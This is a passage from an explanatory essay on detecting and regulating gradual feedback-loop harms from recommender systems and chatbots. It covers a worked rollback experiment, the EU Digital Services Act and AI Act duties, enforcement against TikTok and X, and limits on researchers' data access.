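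A result below the 0.032 threshold for detecting harm is a poor reason to release the change, because the test may have missed a real harm. The company also needs to choose the size of harm it wants to rule out, say 0.05. To do that with the usual confidence, the final estimate has to be below about 0.025. If the estimate is between 0.025 and 0.032, the test should run longer or include more people.

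The limit on individual changes is meant for cases like the opinion example. Suppose that people's answers normally change by about 0.6 standard deviations between surveys. If half of the people moved up by an additional 0.1 standard deviations and half moved down by the same amount, the variance of the changes would rise by about 3%, but the average would stay the same.

Now suppose that by week 8 hostile posts make up 12% of views in the new-ranking regions and 10% in the others, for the second week in a row. The network stops the test and goes back to the old ranking everywhere, but does so in two ways so that it can learn from the rollback. In a random half of the affected regions, it restores only the old weights. In the other half, it also restores the saved model and histories, and keeps data from the test out of later training.

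The right comparison is with the regions that never changed, because an election could have raised hostility everywhere in the meantime. If hostile posts there are still 10% of views, the results might look like this:

| | Week 1 after rollback | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights only | 11% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Old weights, model and histories | 11% | 10.5% | 10.25% |

With the full rollback, the excess halves each week and will soon be gone. With only the old weights restored, it has almost stopped falling, so much of the lasting effect must be in the model or the stored histories. If both rows had stayed near 11%, the likely cause would be changes in people, such as new posting habits or new follows like those in the experiment on X.

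The surveys can't show whether attitudes have recovered. Each kind of rollback covers only about 66 regions, so even a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a remaining effect of 0.03, nearly as large as the one the test was designed to find. To find out, the network would have to keep surveying, or combine the two halves if their results are similar.

If the old settings don't restore the old state, the network will need a new remedy, such as inviting people to review the accounts they followed during the test. A remedy can also start a new loop. Matias and Wright recount that when Instagram restricted searches for content promoting self-harm and eating disorders in 2012, the people promoting it adapted and became more popular. The network should therefore test its remedy in some of the affected regions first, with the same limits for stopping.

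## Who must monitor these effects, and with what data

A platform has little commercial reason to run a monitoring plan like that one and publish the results. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, makes part of this work a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people.

These rules have begun to cover chatbots too. In August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to the list, along with Reddit and Roblox (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web and the law has no category for large AI services. It is less clear how the duties apply to conversations that involve no search.

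### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under Article 34, each company must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. According to Peers, these risks include foreseeable negative effects on elections, civic discourse, public health, minors and mental well-being. The company must consider the design of its recommender and keep the supporting documents for at least three years, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

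This wording covers slow changes because it doesn't require a specific incident. But the extra assessment before a launch may not catch them. A platform can make thousands of small ranking changes, none of which looks critical, and their combined effect could be large.

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Article 37 requires independent audits, and Article 38 requires at least one version of the recommender that doesn't rely on profiling users. Article 40 gives researchers access to data. The European Commission enforces these rules for the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

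### What TikTok measured

In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see. It also accepts that repeatedly watching videos on some themes may harm people's well-being, even if every video follows TikTok's rules. But as Isola (2026) shows in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the company rated this risk only as part of a category that also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the whole category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

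The assessment gives little information about what people saw after a first video on a sensitive theme. Readers can't tell how often similar videos followed, whether they became more extreme or whether they kept people watching.

TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which it uses to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on such themes. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows. Its evidence for the lower rating includes the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works.

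Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each video about loneliness a user watches leads them, through the feed, to watch another 0.8 on average. They would then watch five videos in total, counting the first (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5). If dispersion lowered the 0.8 to 0.5, the total would be two. TikTok might remove the same number of rule-breaking videos in both cases, so to measure the difference it would have to compare users with and without dispersion.

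*Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites an analysis that found TikTok's auditors couldn't verify whether the company had modified its systems during the evaluation. An early test might therefore describe software that TikTok had since replaced.

Auditors can still contradict the companies they audit. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub refused to introduce age checks across its site, and that its auditor rejected its reasons and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. They add that the risk reports and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

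### Enforcement against recommenders

On November 6, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the law. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a reinforcing loop in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Officials said EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

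The Commission thinks TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

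The donated viewing histories described earlier neither support nor contradict the Commission. People's main topics typically changed often, but a small group of vulnerable people could still have kept getting the same theme. Showing that the feed made anyone's mental health worse would require data on the people as well as the videos.

The Commission had already made preliminary findings against TikTok in February and against Instagram and Facebook in July over addictive design, including personalized recommendations. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) covers the Instagram and Facebook case. The Commission opened its first proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and hasn't yet fined the company, according to dpa-AFX's *TikTok gefährdet mentale Gesundheit*. Critics say the Commission is too hesitant, and it replies that its decisions have to hold up in court.

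### How researchers' requests have fared

Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that are already public, such as posts. For anything else, they have to apply through a national regulator, which vets them and their project.

Even public data have been hard to get. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. It found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) notes that the access X offered was equivalent to a subscription anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

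The pressure has had some effect. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International access to public data for research ahead of Hungary's elections. In July the Commission accepted X's promise of free access and faster decisions. But Samuel (2026) wrote that month in *X's Data Access Remedies* that a project that tracks applications hadn't recorded X giving any researcher direct access.

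The route to non-public data fully opened only in October 2025. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most requests will go to the Irish regulator, which published guidance in February 2026. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, written by the law firm Matheson some time after that, says the regulator had not yet used its power to make a platform release data and had reportedly rejected one application.

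### Feedback loops in the AI Act

The EU's other main law on these systems, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), explicitly mentions feedback loops in Article 15(4), which covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain (European Commission, *Article 15*).

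High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley. Hiring software that learns only about the people it selects is a clear example. Policing software like that in the model described earlier is a less certain case, because it scores areas instead of individuals. Ordinary social media feeds aren't on the list.

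The rule is also narrower than the problem. A system that predicts clicks accurately while gradually changing people's tastes might not count as biased. The phrase "continue to learn" describes continuous training better than it describes a model that stays fixed until its developer replaces it, though both can produce the same loop.

Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027.

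The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 itself isn't postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system are, so in practice developers have nothing to monitor under it until the new dates. Systems on the market by then can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. A hiring system released in early 2027 might therefore keep learning for years without having to comply with Article 15.

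The same amendment makes the DSA's risk assessments, safeguards and audits the first step in any assessment of AI built into a very large platform, such as its feed.

### Laws that wait for an incident

American state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, rely partly on incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

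Suppose a chatbot made 100 million people slightly more certain of their political views every month. No incident would occur on any particular day, so no reporting deadline would start. Even the deaths that press reports have linked to delusional spirals happened in separate cases. A slow change would probably be reported only if it contributed to a sudden event that itself met the definition of an incident.

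The EU's AI Act is a little broader because its definition of "serious incidents" includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Gradual discrimination by a hiring system could therefore qualify once somebody discovered it, but a company could discover it only by looking for a trend.

### Privacy, cost and speech

Testing whether individuals have changed may require linking what they watched to their answers about politics or mental health. Such records can identify people even without their names. Matheson lists confidentiality, data security and data protection law among the issues that make vetted requests difficult. The European Union now lets developers use sensitive data to look for bias in any AI system where this is strictly necessary, especially where outputs influence later inputs, but it doesn't require them to look.

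Platforms also have secrets to protect. Spammers and competitors could use detailed ranking weights, and X left the weights out of its published description of its feed. Cost is another objection. At $5 per answer, the previous section's four surveys of 266,000 people each would cost about $5.3 million, which Meta could easily afford but a university or a small platform could not.

The most serious objection is that governments could use these powers to shape speech. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the decision against X censorship. Marsh and Seiling reject this and point out that the dispute over data concerned posts that were already public. The objection is stronger in the TikTok case. Videos about sadness are legal, and some viewers may find comfort in them. If a regulator can fine a company for showing too many, it gains some influence over which subjects reach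 a large audience. Giving more weight to users' stated preferences, as the Commission proposes, is less open to this objection than deciding which themes are harmful.

However, the record gives reason to doubt that companies assess themselves well. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and address scam advertisements adequately. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Meta's first four annual assessments all identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged. Two civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, found that the first round of risk reports lacked data on whether safeguards work. Companies also have a reason not to measure harm carefully, because doing so creates evidence against them.

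### What the available data can test

Even full compliance with Article 40 would leave gaps.

| What a test needs | Public data | Non-public data, through a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| What each person saw | No | Possibly |
| Feeds assigned at random | No | Only if the platform has already run a suitable test |
| Repeated surveys of the same people | No | Only if the platform has already done them |
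| Old models and stored histories | No | Only if the platform kept them |

Public data are incomplete even as a record of posts. Stravato Emes cites findings that the platforms' research tools omit about half of the content shown in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's "For You" feed. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts become inaccessible within weeks. Stravato Emes also argues that even complete platform data would show only what a system did, not how it affected people.

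Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no power to run new experiments on a platform. Article 38 partly makes up for this by requiring every very large platform to offer a feed without profiling. Researchers can therefore pay volunteers to use one feed or the other, assigned at random, and survey them before and after. Gauthier and colleagues did much the same with X's two feeds in the United States. But people who switch feeds still follow the accounts they followed before, as happened in that study.

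Under the current rules, researchers can study what a feed shows and how it affects volunteers, if platforms and regulators release the data. Detecting a change across a whole population requires regional experiments, which the rules can't support because only the platforms can run them.

The Commission could ask for such a test in the TikTok case. The EU has about 240 medium-sized statistical regions, nearly as many as the monitoring plan needs. TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal in a random half of them. It could then publish, for each region, how many similar videos people saw on average after a first one and how their survey answers changed. These regional averages would not reveal anyone's viewing history or TikTok's ranking weights. The test would probably still underestimate the full effect, because many creators have viewers in both halves.
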